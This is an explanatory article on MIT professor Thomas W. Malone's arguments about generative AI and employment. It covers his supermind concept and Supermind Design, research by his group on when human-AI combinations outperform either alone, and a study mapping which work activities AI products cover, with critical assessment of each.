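# Thomas W. Malone on generative AI and the future of jobs

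## Malone's argument that computers should join human groups

Thomas W. Malone is a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how people organise work and how computers change that organisation. On artificial intelligence and jobs he is an optimist. He thinks people worry too much about how many jobs computers will take, and give too little thought to what people and computers could do together. He held this view before generative AI became widely known and has held it since. (Generative AI means systems that produce new text, images, code or other content on request. Large language models such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, are the best-known kind.)

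Malone came to the subject through psychology and computing. He earned a doctorate in psychology at Stanford in 1980 and worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, according to his CV at MIT Sloan (2023). He is the founding director of the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence and has co-founded four software companies. According to MIT Sloan's profile page, *Thomas W. Malone*, he predicted in 1987 many of the later developments in electronic business, including online buying and selling. His book *The Future of Work* (2004) summarised two decades of his research, and *Superminds* (2018) contains most of the ideas he now applies to generative AI.

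When *Superminds* came out, Malone's advice on jobs was "We should probably relax about this". He was speaking in an interview that Baskin wrote up for MIT Sloan as *In 'Superminds,' an argument for calm about robots, artificial intelligence, and jobs*. He said past automation had not led to long-term mass unemployment and had let people and machines do new things, so new jobs would probably outnumber the lost ones. He still wanted displaced workers to get retraining, better matching to jobs and, if necessary, financial support. He was also calm because he thought every AI program of the day could do only specialised tasks and human-level AI was probably many decades away.

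### From "humans in the loop" to "computers in the group"

Malone's fullest short statement of the argument since ChatGPT's release is *Shaping a collaborative future*, a March 2024 interview in Asian Management Insights. The argument is based on his term "supermind", which he defines as a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent. Examples include companies, governments, labour markets, scientific communities and the editors of Wikipedia.

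Malone begins by arguing that human groups have done almost everything humans have ever accomplished. In *Superminds*, his published conversation with the Deloitte consultants Guszcza and Schwartz (2019), his examples range from the invention of language to the turkey sandwiches he usually has for lunch. He also has some evidence that a group's ability differs from that of its members. He and his colleagues built a kind of IQ test for groups and found a single statistical factor that predicted how well a group would do on a wide range of tasks. The members' average intelligence was only loosely related to this factor (he called the correlation "moderate" in 2019 and "weak" in 2024). Groups scored higher when their members were good at guessing emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and when nobody dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also did better, mostly because women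 scored higher on the eyes test. These findings give a reason to care how a group is put together, but because they are about people, they give no reason to expect that adding a computer will improve it.

Based on this history, Malone recommends starting with the human group that already does the work and adding computers to it, which he calls moving to "computers in the group". People who discuss AI at work often want to keep "humans in the loop". He told Guszcza and Schwartz that they usually mean computers will do almost everything, with a few people around in case something goes wrong.

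Computers would then contribute specialised skills, such as arithmetic and certain kinds of pattern recognition, while people "do the rest". They would also provide "hyperconnectivity", which Malone thinks may matter more. This means linking people to other people, and often to computers, at a scale and in ways that were impossible before, as Wikipedia and Facebook do. In 2019 he argued that people overrate AI because an intelligent machine is easy to imagine but hard to build. He thought they underrated connected groups because these were easier to build than to imagine.

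Malone therefore thinks less effort should go into counting the jobs that computers will take away. In an MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast recorded after ChatGPT appeared, he argued that everyone can picture the jobs at risk because they exist today, whereas future jobs sound as odd now as "website designer" would have sounded to his grandfather, who moved to a farm in New Mexico in the 1930s. This is a fair warning that such counts can overlook new jobs, but it doesn't establish how large those gains will be, and people whose jobs are disappearing still need to know about those losses.

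### Augmentation, synergy and replacement

"Working together" can mean quite different things for employment, and terms from Malone's research group help to separate them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines augmentation as a person working with AI performing better than the person alone, and synergy as the pair performing better than either alone. Replacement, in the ordinary sense, means that AI does a task without the person who used to do it.

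Suppose a clerk working alone sorts 70 out of 100 claims correctly, the software alone sorts 90, and the two together sort 85. This is augmentation without synergy. The clerk is much more accurate with the software, but an employer who cares only about accuracy would do better to use the software alone. Augmentation therefore doesn't rule out replacement, and on performance alone, the employer has a reason to keep both only if there is synergy.

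Malone had seen synergy in one of his early experiments. He and Yiftach Nagar trained programs to predict the next play in American football games, then let the programs trade alongside people in prediction markets, where participants buy and sell bets on what will happen. Malone (2019) reported in the slides *Human-Computer Collaboration* that the combined forecasts were more accurate than those of people or computers alone.

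### Five ways for a group to decide

Malone sorts superminds by how they make decisions. The examples of what computers change are his, from the 2024 interview.

| Form | How the group decides | What computers change |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | The group delegates decisions to particular members | At Google, algorithms make the operational decisions behind each page of search results, and people manage, train and maintain the algorithms |
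| Democracy | Members vote | In a "liquid democracy" people vote on the issues they care about and hand their other votes to a human proxy or a computer |
| Market | Buyers and sellers make agreements in pairs, which add up to the group's decision | Programs trade in financial markets alongside people |
| Community | Members reach an informal consensus based on shared norms and reputations | People and bots edit the same Wikipedia pages |
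| Ecosystem | The most powerful get what they want, and the fittest survive | Computers shift the balance of power, for example through killer robots in war |

Most organisations mix several of these. A company is formally a hierarchy, but it also contains a labour market and various communities. In the podcast, Malone described what happens when a community inside the firm doesn't want to do what the hierarchy has ordered.

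The scheme is most useful for explaining why one form of organisation prevails over another. Malone argues that hierarchies are common partly because they need little communication beyond passing problems up and directions down. A democracy has to inform everybody, collect their opinions and count the votes, which is why most democratic governments hold votes only every few years. Computers make this communication much easier, so forms of organisation that once needed too much of it become practical. This mechanism is real and doesn't depend on machines being clever. The scheme is much weaker as a guide to employment. Almost any group fits one of the five forms, and the list doesn't indicate which form will prevail in a given industry or how many people it will employ.

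The risks that Malone concedes also arise from these forms. Fake news can make a democracy more stupid. Social media companies run online communities but earn their money in an advertising market, so they often design their filtering algorithms to raise advertising revenue at the expense of users, some of whom become addicted to their news feeds. Killer robots fall under the ecosystem form. When the interviewer asked about perils, Malone named these cases but not unemployment. He said there was no guarantee that computers would make things better, but that he was optimistic about the long term.

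### People as managers of computers

Malone argued in 2024 that, however much computers can accomplish, "we will probably still want humans" to set the computers' goals and judge the results by human values. People will therefore often manage computers as well as other people. He describes Google's search engine as already working this way.

Malone thinks computers will sometimes manage people, as well as the reverse. Talking to Guszcza and Schwartz, he placed computers on a scale from tools, which need constant attention, through assistants and peers to managers. His example of a manager is the traffic light, which took over from police officers directing cars at busy junctions, and people accept this as normal. Another of his examples is Foldit, in which people propose new ways to fold protein molecules and the computer evaluates the energy of each proposal. Since the computer does the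 judging in Foldit, the judging that Malone reserves for people must be the kind that depends on values, on whether a result is worth having at all. That may be a fairly small part of what managers now do.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist who, like Malone, works at MIT, told a New York Times panel that the current view has AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing much of the work while people "just need to supervise them". He called this "very unrealistic", as Daniel (2026) reported in *Who will actually thrive in the hybrid A.I.-human work force?*. Acemoglu was discussing a general view, not answering Malone, who makes the milder claim that people will "often" manage computers, which leaves room for other work. The milder claim still has a problem, because an organisation can keep humans in charge of its goals and need very few of them. Google's arrangement, for example,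 works because nobody has to look at each query.

### Supermind Design at Changi Airport

Malone's centre has turned these ideas into Supermind Design, a method for inventing new kinds of groups. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Supermind Design Primer* (2021) describes the method as a set of "moves", questions that lead a person from one idea to the next. Some are common to many creativity techniques: looking at the parts of the problem, looking at the larger problem it belongs to, and looking for analogies. Three are specific to superminds. Groupify means considering which of the five kinds of group could do the job, Cognify means breaking the job into mental processes (sensing, remembering, creating options, deciding, learning), and Technify means looking for technologies that could help. One worked example in the primer starts with how a doctor can diagnose depression, then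 considers the health system and society, and ends with using machine learning to detect signs of depression in the way people communicate on social networks.

In the 2024 interview, Malone said his team was using the method with Singapore's Changi Airport. The team wanted to make aeroplane turnaround more efficient and flexible. This is the process between a plane's arrival at the gate and its pushback, when passengers get off, others prepare to board, and crews refuel the plane and move baggage and food. The team also wanted to look at dividing the work of security screening between AI and people. Malone described opportunities his team was exploring and gave no results.

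He also did not go through the moves for a turnaround. A hypothetical example, using the method's questions and purely illustrative answers, gives an idea of how they work.

Suppose a coordinator now tells each crew when to approach the plane, which makes the turnaround a hierarchy. Groupifying it means trying out the alternatives to a hierarchy. In a market, the fuelling, baggage and catering firms could bid for minutes beside the aircraft, and a caterer running late could pay the fuellers to swap. In a community, the crews could settle the order by custom, helped by a shared screen that shows who is behind. In a democracy, the crews could vote every month or so on the standard order of work, since voting makes little sense while a plane is waiting. In an ecosystem, the crew whose truck arrived first would go first, which an airport presumably wants to avoid.

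Cognifying the market means identifying the thinking it requires. Before anyone can bid sensibly, someone has to sense how much baggage is still in the hold and remember how long similar flights took to unload. Someone also has to create a few possible sequences and decide between them. To learn from the result, the airport has to compare the planned pushback time with the actual one. Separating these steps can show that the problem is in a different step than expected. For example, the coordinator may make good decisions but find out too late that the catering truck is stuck.

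In the next step, Technify, cameras could follow the trucks, and an assistant program could warn of delays. A program acting as a peer could bid against human dispatchers for minutes, and one acting as a manager could send each crew to its next plane. People would still choose the system's goals, including how much to value punctuality when the crews are tired, and Malone expects them to keep this role.

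Malone leads a project in M3S, a Singapore-MIT research programme on people and machines. The project, M3S's *T6. Designing and Allocating Tasks in Human-Machine Teams*, seeks a general scientific foundation for designing human-computer groups. Another M3S project is closer to a working system. Its model case is the allocation of aircraft stands at Changi, according to M3S's *T7. Human Workers and Resource Allocation Optimization*. In an article by the programme's parent body, SMART (2025), a researcher said the team envisions coordinating gates, stands and staff in real time.

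The moves help people define problems and generate ideas. The primer relies on ordinary means, such as prototypes and ratings, for the separate stage of evaluating those ideas. The centre has also built Supermind Ideator, software that uses a large language model to run the moves automatically, which Rick, Giacomelli and colleagues (2023) describe in *Supermind Ideator*. With the consultancy Accenture, the centre applied both the method and the software to the problem of matching employers with workers. Laubacher, Heyman and colleagues (2024), in *Using Supermind Design and Generative AI to reinvent the Future of Work*, report two small pilot studies from that project, one of them with about 100 Accenture staff. The results were encouraging but not statistically significant on every dimension, and the team concluded that a rigorous test would need hundreds of participants. This work does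 not show that a group redesigned with the method performs better than the one it replaced.

### Whether people stay necessary

Malone's argument is weakest where he infers the future from the past. Groups that included people did almost everything, but that doesn't mean groups will continue to need people. Farms once used horses for almost all their work, and most no longer need them. Malone's own definition allows for groups without people, since he told Guszcza and Schwartz that a supermind could consist only of computers.

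In 2018 Malone had a good reason to set that possibility aside, because machines lacked general intelligence. He wrote in *Superminds*, in a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that people would supply "whatever skills and general intelligence the machines don't yet have". In 2019 he said that a five-year-old could hold a more sensible conversation, on a much wider range of topics, than any computer program. By 2024 he said that ChatGPT could hold intelligent conversations on "an amazing range of topics". If "the rest" that people do can shrink that much in five years, it is a poor basis for a long-term forecast about jobs.

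Malone also points out that ChatGPT would have been impossible without the vast amount of human writing it was trained on. That's true, and it helps correct the picture of AI as alien to human society. But people have already made that contribution, and nobody has to keep employing them for it.

Malone's better defence is about what people want, and progress in AI weakens it less. In 2019 he said that even if machines could do everything better and cheaper than people, which he thought was probably at least many decades away, we would still want people for some things, such as company, live theatre and football. Likewise, he forecast in 2024 that we will "probably still want" humans to set goals, whatever machines can do. That forecast depends on who "we" are. A firm under competitive pressure may not want what its workers or the public want, and Malone himself describes social media as a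 case of a market overriding users' interests. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, treat the future of work as highly uncertain and consider scenarios ranging from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour, which the history of superminds does not rule out.

For the nearer future, much depends on whether mixed groups perform better. Malone told the MIT podcast that he had expected it to be easy to combine people and computers in ways that greatly improved performance, but that it had turned out to be "a lot harder than I thought". The average results support this. In both the 2024 meta-analysis and the update on generative AI by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, the combinations did better than people working alone but worse than the better of the two partners.

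## When people and AI together do better than either alone

The best evidence on whether people and AI do better together comes from Malone's own research group. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well the two did it together. They found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These gave 370 results to compare, because many of the experiments had several conditions or several measures of performance. Most of the AI systems were of the older kind that classifies or predicts.

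Requiring all three measurements excluded a lot of research. Experimenters often compare people who have AI with people who don't, without testing the AI alone. Such studies can detect augmentation but not synergy.

### How the effect size works

Some experiments scored accuracy, others errors or quality. To put them on one scale, the team computed an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

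The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. The baseline for augmentation is the person alone, and the baseline for synergy is either the person or the AI, whichever did better on average in that experiment.

The clerk from earlier sorted 70 claims correctly alone and 85 with software that sorted 90 correctly by itself. If the standard deviation is 10 claims, augmentation is (85 − 70) ÷ 10 = 1.5, and synergy is (85 − 90) ÷ 10 = −0.5, before the small correction. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

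| What the team compared | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy, person stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy, AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

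Malone called the overall synergy result "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

The negative average is fairly solid. It stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when the team left out any one result, experiment or paper, and they found no sign that journals had favoured studies with synergy. They did find signs of such a bias for augmentation, so 0.64 is probably somewhat too high. The enormous variation between results is a bigger concern. About 98% of the variation in synergy reflects something other than chance in sampling participants, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

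### Knowing whom to trust

The last two rows of the table matter most for employment. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks. Participants saw each case along with the AI's prediction, and some also read how accurate the AI was on cases of that type.

In one task, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and the two together with 69%, which was better than people but worse than the AI. In another task, classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, more than either alone.

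Malone's explanation is that whoever is better at the task is probably also better at knowing "when to trust the AI and when to trust the human". A rough estimate of how much this could matter assumes that people and the AI make mistakes independently and that any answer they agree on stands. In the hotel task, they would disagree on about 48% of reviews, and the combined score of 69% would mean that people settled about 60% of those disagreements correctly. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have settled 69% of those disagreements correctly. In the bird task, when exactly one party was right, people would have chosen the right answer about 86% of the time, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. Real mistakes probably overlap more, but people's judgement clearly improved the results in the bird task and worsened them in the hotel task.

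The explanation is still a hypothesis, and who made the final decision may account for part of the pattern. In more than 95% of the systems, people decided after getting the AI's input, even where the AI was better at the task. A different arrangement might have reduced the loss in performance in those cases.

Synergy is also possible when the AI is better than people at the task. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, an earlier version of this research, lists 79 results from papers published in 2021. In one study of mathematics teaching, people alone scored 35%, the computer 51% and the two together 60%. By contrast, people choosing which drug to prescribe gained almost nothing from an AI that scored 67%. They scored 36% alone and between 34% and 37% with its help.

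### Creation tasks

Participants in decision tasks chose from a fixed set of options, while those in creation tasks produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the meta-analysis, collaborations on many creative tasks were "often better than the best of humans or AI working independently".

That goes further than the data. The creation estimate of 0.19 has a confidence interval that includes zero, so it doesn't reliably show on its own that a person and AI together beat the better of the two. The difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant, but creation tasks could go better than decision tasks without the pair beating its better member. The evidence is also thin, since only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks. "Often" may be true of individual results, but it is a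 weak basis for advising companies.

The team has a plausible reason to expect more from creation tasks. Making a good picture takes an idea of what it should look like, which people may supply, and a lot of routine detail, which AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, so their work largely overlapped. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but this came from only four results, and the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which includes both a sizable loss and a large gain.

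### The group's own experiments with generative AI

Malone's group also ran its own experiments on creation tasks. These used early models and are now dated, but one of them shows something about jobs that can't be seen in the averages.

*A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (2022), a preprint by Andres Campero, Michelle Vaccaro, Malone and others, reports on 100 programmers and 50 non-programmers who built web pages with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released before ChatGPT. According to the later version, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, the team hired participants on the freelancing site Upwork and asked them to copy two sample pages, one with 27 components and one with 13. Programmers did one page with GPT-3 and the other without. With GPT-3, a participant described a component in English, such as a green button with certain words on it,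 and the model wrote the code and displayed the result. Participants earned $10 plus up to $10 for each correct page, with more for faster work.

Programmers were 27% faster with GPT-3 after the team adjusted for the page, the order of the tasks and differences between individuals. The plain ratio of average speeds shows a 17% increase, with a confidence interval of 4% to 32%. The cost saving was not statistically significant.

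More strikingly, non-programmers with GPT-3 worked about as fast as programmers who had it. The programmers cost about 40% more per page in the adjusted comparison, although the unadjusted gap was 20% and could have been chance. Neither GPT-3 nor the non-programmers could have done the task alone, so the preprint calls this "a very strong form of human-computer synergy". Such synergy gives employers a reason to keep a person in the process, but it also lets them replace a programmer with someone cheaper.

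The condition that the computer could not manage alone did not hold for long. In a 2023 report included in *Peer Review Information*, *Nature Human Behaviour*'s published correspondence on the meta-analysis, a referee noted that GPT-4 could already code faster and better than many people. The referee suspected that the advantage of combining people and AI had therefore disappeared. The team cut the GPT-3 work from the paper after another referee found it less compelling than the review of other people's experiments.

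The 2022 review of the 79 results had already found no improvement on average. The team also asked researchers in the field what they expected such a review to show, and 49 replied. Their median guess was that combinations of people and AI would do 20% better than the better of the two alone, but the actual average was 4% worse.

DesignAID (2023) was a tool for designers in which a language model proposed a range of ideas in words and an image generator turned them into pictures. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Generative AI and Collective Intelligence* describes a study in which 87 designers rated the generated images as more inspiring, enjoyable and useful than an image search on Pinterest. Making the ideas highly diverse, a main purpose of the tool, made the images somewhat more inspiring but no more useful or enjoyable. The ratings don't show whether the finished designs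 were better.

In 2024, Heyman, Rick and colleagues reported an experiment in which people using the centre's Supermind Ideator software produced significantly more innovative ideas than people using ChatGPT or people working alone. Rick and colleagues had built the original version on GPT-3.5, with added prompts, extra training and an interface that leads users through creative techniques. The comparison with ChatGPT supports Malone's view that the process matters as well as the model. Neither comparison was with AI working alone, so they demonstrate augmentation but do not test synergy.

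### The objection about rare errors

One referee for the journal argued that people stay involved in tasks where algorithms can already beat them on average, such as predicting who will break bail or reading medical scans, because of unusual cases in which a mistake would do great harm. In software, an error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a system, so a person who checks the output may be worth having even if the checking makes the work much slower.

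Malone's team accepted the point, according to correspondence published by Nature Human Behaviour. They added a passage recommending measures that account for the consequences of different errors, and said that augmentation is an appropriate benchmark in such high-stakes settings. They also agreed that AI may outperform people on a growing number of tasks, but denied that this would end human-AI collaboration.

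This is a good objection, and it limits how far the meta-analysis supports dismissing staff. But it justifies keeping staff only if they catch the AI's errors. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests in which experts often struggled to recognise the AI's mistakes and recover from them. An employer who keeps a radiologist for the rare case the AI gets badly wrong has to check that the radiologist notices the error.

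### Newer models and better-trained partners

The 2024 data ended in June 2023, so newer models might have changed the results. The October 2026 update on generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues uses almost entirely different studies. Augmentation was 0.53 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), based on 1,955 results from 420 papers. Synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), but this figure is based on much less data because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone. It looks worse than the 2024 figure of −0.23, but the intervals overlap, and removing unusual experiments brings it to −0.20. These results suggest that generative AI has not eliminated the problem.

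AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for this update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they acknowledge is a small audit. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so its evidence lags behind the newest models.

In the update, combinations of people and generative AI beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was the stronger of the two, but not where the person was. When the person is stronger, a combination must beat the person to show synergy. The update therefore gives less reason than the 2024 result to expect large gains on tasks where people are still ahead.

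Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results, for both augmentation and synergy. Malone's group had hoped for this, but the analysis was exploratory. The team tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) blame the design of the older experiments. They reexamined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback.

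When participants got explanations of the AI's output but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, it was 0.30, but that estimate came from only 24 results and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. This might be why explanations made no difference on average in the 2024 analysis, because an explanation is hard to use if people never find out whether it was any good. But none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the link may not be causal.

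People in real jobs often have months to learn, so this is a serious criticism of drawing conclusions from half an hour in a laboratory. But the benefit depends on what they learn. In three studies with data on each trial, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to go along with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Learning to follow the AI brings the pair closer to the AI's own level, but to do better than the AI, people also have to learn when it is wrong.

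Some people may be better at working with AI than others. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points. People who were good at reasoning about what others think gained more from working with AI, but did no better when working alone. This resembles Malone's finding that groups do well when their members read emotions well, and is some evidence that his results on human groups also apply to groups that include computers. However, Malone would call the 29-point gain augmentation rather than synergy, because it is an improvement on people's own scores.

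### Replacement and redesign

If AI keeps improving, it will overtake people on more tasks. In the 2024 estimates, synergy is 0.46 on tasks where people are stronger and −0.54 on tasks where AI is stronger. A simple weighted average of the two falls below zero once AI is stronger on about 46% of tasks. The experiments don't show that synergy on an individual task would fall this way as AI improves. But if the pattern holds, AI alone will do better than people and AI together on more tasks, at least on the measures the experimenters chose.

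Augmentation, the gain people get from using AI, is a misleading measure of whether the combination beats AI alone. In the 2024 data, it was 0.74 where the AI was stronger and 0.46 where the person was. A company that only compares its staff with and without AI will therefore tend to see the biggest improvements on tasks where the AI would do better without them. The comparison won't show that the staff are lowering the result. MIT Sloan reports that Vaccaro advises companies to run randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the combination. This is sound advice, but some workers have reason to fear that the tests will show AI does better alone.

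Malone does not think companies should give up on combining people and AI. He told MIT Sloan that the task is more about redesigning the whole process of how they work together than about dividing subtasks between them. Vaccaro and colleagues say a successful process needs people to be better at some parts of the task, AI to be better at others, and a way to assign each part to whichever does it better. Most of the experiments they reviewed did not try this. Poor average results from people who look at an AI's output and then decide are not evidence against a process in which people and AI do different parts of the work.

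This is a fair reply to the average result, and the 2026 finding on divided work gives it some support, but it is a weaker reply to the worry about jobs. Progress in AI may remove the first of the three conditions, that people are better at some parts of the work. In MIT Sloan's press release, Malone suggested leaving background research, pattern recognition, predictions and data analysis to AI, while people spot nuances and apply their understanding of the context. That already transfers a large amount of work to AI, and the share he left to people could shrink.

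Redesign can also cut jobs directly. MIT Sloan's account of Malone's advice gives the example of a furniture maker that wants to automate mass production. The company would have to consider automating both the assembly of a wardrobe and the job of moving it across the factory floor once it is finished. The factory could be much better as a result, but it would no longer need the people who did either job.

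## Which work activities AI can be used for

To divide a task well between people and AI, a company has to know which parts AI can do. Malone's group has tried to map this for all kinds of work. Malone told The Boston Globe, as quoted by MIT Sloan, that his team looks mainly at "the detailed activities that people and machines do at work". Many other forecasts about AI and employment start from jobs.

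In *Where can AI be used?* (March 2026), Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues built a family tree of work activities and sorted thousands of AI products and millions of robots into it. Malone is the paper's corresponding author. The team calls the tree an ontology, a computer science term for a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. They use "AI applicability" to mean whether, or how far, people can use AI for an activity, and they estimate it from how much AI already exists for that activity.

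### Building the tree

The team started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of over 900 occupations and about 20,000 tasks. Many of the tasks combine several activities. For example, "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" is a single entry, although a program that can order supplies can't put them on a shelf. The team used a language model to split the entries into pairs of a verb and an object, such as "store supplies", which they call atomic activities. This produced 40,825 pairs, but only 15,989 different ones, because many occupations share activities.

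O*NET's own grouping puts similar tasks in different categories. Inspecting equipment is in one branch and inspecting operational processes in another, while taking equipment apart to inspect it counts as handling and moving objects. Cai and colleagues wanted all inspection in one place, because a vision system that can check equipment for defects can probably check materials too.

They first grouped the activities by meaning using WordNet, a database that links each word to more general ones (walking, for example, is a kind of moving). People then edited this draft with help from language models. For instance, WordNet treats typing as a kind of writing, but the editors moved it to the physical activities because a person can type random characters.

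The tree starts with "Act", which divides into "Think" (acting on information), "Do" (acting on physical objects) and "Interact" (acting with other people or activities). One path runs from "Think" through "Create information", "Decide" and "Select" to "Select method". The tree has 39,603 entries, and just over half are the original O*NET items at the ends of the branches. Some activities have two parents. For example, transferring information is both a kind of thinking and a kind of interacting.

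### Inheritance

Cai and colleagues assume that what is true of a general activity in the tree is usually true of its more specialised kinds, a principle called inheritance. If AI is good at "Write", it can probably write an email, even if nobody has checked. Exceptions can override this assumption. The team's example is writing a deeply personal love letter, where AI is much less applicable than it is to writing in general.

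They also use the tree to think about AI that doesn't exist yet. None of the AI systems in their data puts clothes on anyone, so "Dress (clothes)" scores 0%. If somebody builds a robot that can, the tree shows that it might be used to dress children, patients who can't dress themselves, shop mannequins and cadavers, the last of which few people would have thought of.

This is useful as a checklist but less reliable as a prediction, because the four jobs share a verb but differ a lot in difficulty. A mannequin keeps still and feels nothing, while a patient may be in pain and a child may run away. A robot could be ready to work with mannequins many years before it is ready to work with patients. Somebody has to enter such exceptions by hand, and finding them is most of the work of forecasting.

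Cai and colleagues' measure of applicability also has a problem. It adds up all the AI products below an activity in the tree, so a few descendants with many products can give the parent a high score, which is then passed down to all the others. This doesn't fit their reasoning that an activity probably suits AI if most of its descendants do. For example, the group of activities called "Create information – other" holds 18% of all the software applications, but 123 of its 222 atomic activities have none.

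The team offers three possible reasons for such gaps: the technology isn't good enough yet, it wouldn't pay, or nobody has noticed the opportunity. All three are plausible, and an entrepreneur might want a list of the gaps. But treating every gap as a possible opportunity means that none can be evidence against inheritance. Since the applications have launch dates, a fair test would be to see whether the tree as it stood in 2022 predicts which empty activities had applications by 2025. Cai and colleagues leave this kind of validation to future work.

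### Sorting and pricing the AI

The software data came from There's An AI For That, a website that lists AI products. The site supplied descriptions of 13,275 applications launched between November 2013 and July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used each description and the full tree to assign the application to the most specific activity that covered its main purpose.

Seven of the paper's authors checked this by classifying 30 applications themselves. To compare two classifications, they measured how much of the path from the top of the tree the two have in common:

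similarity = 2N ÷ (N₁ + N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of steps from the top to each classification, and N is the number of steps to the point where the paths separate. Two classifications that are each six steps down and separate after four would score 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. The human experts' classifications averaged 0.58 when compared with each other, and GPT-5.1's averaged 0.63 when compared with theirs. The experts rated the model's choices as at least as good as their own in 81% of cases. So the model did about as well as the people who know the tree best. Because those people often disagreed about the finer branches, the results for broad categories are much more reliable than those for single activities.

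The robot data were simpler to sort. The International Federation of Robotics counted 20.8 million robots installed in 2024, in 66 categories. Two of the researchers matched each category to an activity by hand. Nearly 77% of the robots clean floors.

Counting a robot vacuum cleaner and a surgical robot as one unit each makes little sense, so the team converted everything into estimated market value. For software, each application's share of the market is its

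number of saves × price × billing frequency

divided by the total of this product for all the applications. A "save" is a visitor to the website bookmarking the application. For robots, the team estimated relative prices and scaled them until prices times units matched the revenue of each part of the industry. Surgical robots show how much difference this makes. There were only 6,612 of them, but at about $1.8 million each they come to $11.9 billion, slightly more than the $11.2 billion for the whole domestic segment.

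### Where the value lies

| Branch | Share of software applications | Share of robots | Share of estimated market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 92% | 2% | 72% |
| Do | 0% | 89% | 12% |
| Interact | 32% | 11% | 48% |

The columns can add up to more than 100% because some activities belong to two branches. Creating information accounts for 36% of the market value and transferring information for 26%, while deciding, planning and analysing account for comparatively little. Only 1.6% of activities account for over 60% of the value. The activities with the most software applications include generating images, creating videos and writing content.

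The 72% share for information activities and the 12% share for physical activities depend heavily on a single subtraction. Cai and colleagues subtracted $46.1 billion for robots from an estimated $186.4 billion for the whole AI market in 2024, which left software with 75%. Information activities account for 92% of the software value, which is already 69% of the total. Physical activities account for about half of the robot value, which gives the 12%. Different market estimates would change both figures. The robot data also exclude military robots and self-driving passenger vehicles, and including them would probably raise the physical share. However, only a very large correction would put physical activities ahead of information activities.

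The number of applications grew rapidly after 2022, as generative AI spread. There were 629 by 2021 and 12,399 by 2024. The range of activities they cover grew much more slowly, but it is unclear how much it grew. Cai and colleagues write that coverage grew "by only a factor of 1.2" over two years in which the number of applications grew sixfold. Elsewhere they write that the number of activities with applications "more than doubled" between 2022 and 2024. The two statements agree only if "a factor of 1.2" means growth of 120%, not 20%.

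Their other numbers fit the doubling better. Coverage was 2.4% of activities in 2021. By 2025, 92% of the applications fell within 6.8% of activities, so coverage had nearly tripled, assuming the team counted activities the same way both times. If coverage had grown by only 20% from 2022 to 2024, most of the growth would have had to come from the roughly 2,000 applications launched in 2022 and 2025, and hardly any from the 10,000 launched in between, which seems unlikely.

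Robots spread even less. Their distribution across work activities barely changed between 2015 and 2024, apart from a rise in cleaning. The industry's fairly fixed categories may hide some new uses, however.

### From products to jobs

All of this describes products on offer, which may have few users. Weighting by saves and price helps, but a save only shows that a visitor to one website was interested, and price is a poor guide to how much work AI does. An application listed as free adds nothing to the market value, however many people rely on it. If competition halves the price of AI translation, the measured value of translation falls even if AI does more of the translating.

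General-purpose AI is a bigger problem because each application is counted under only one activity, according to its main purpose. One chat service in the data, 04-x, can hold a conversation, summarise documents and write text, but GPT-5.1 filed it under "Converse". An agent that could do half the tasks in an office would also count once. This undermines the team's conclusion that AI has so far brought depth in a few activities rather than breadth. Developers have little reason to launch a separate product for a small task that a general chatbot already does well enough, so an activity with no applications listed may be one that AI already does.

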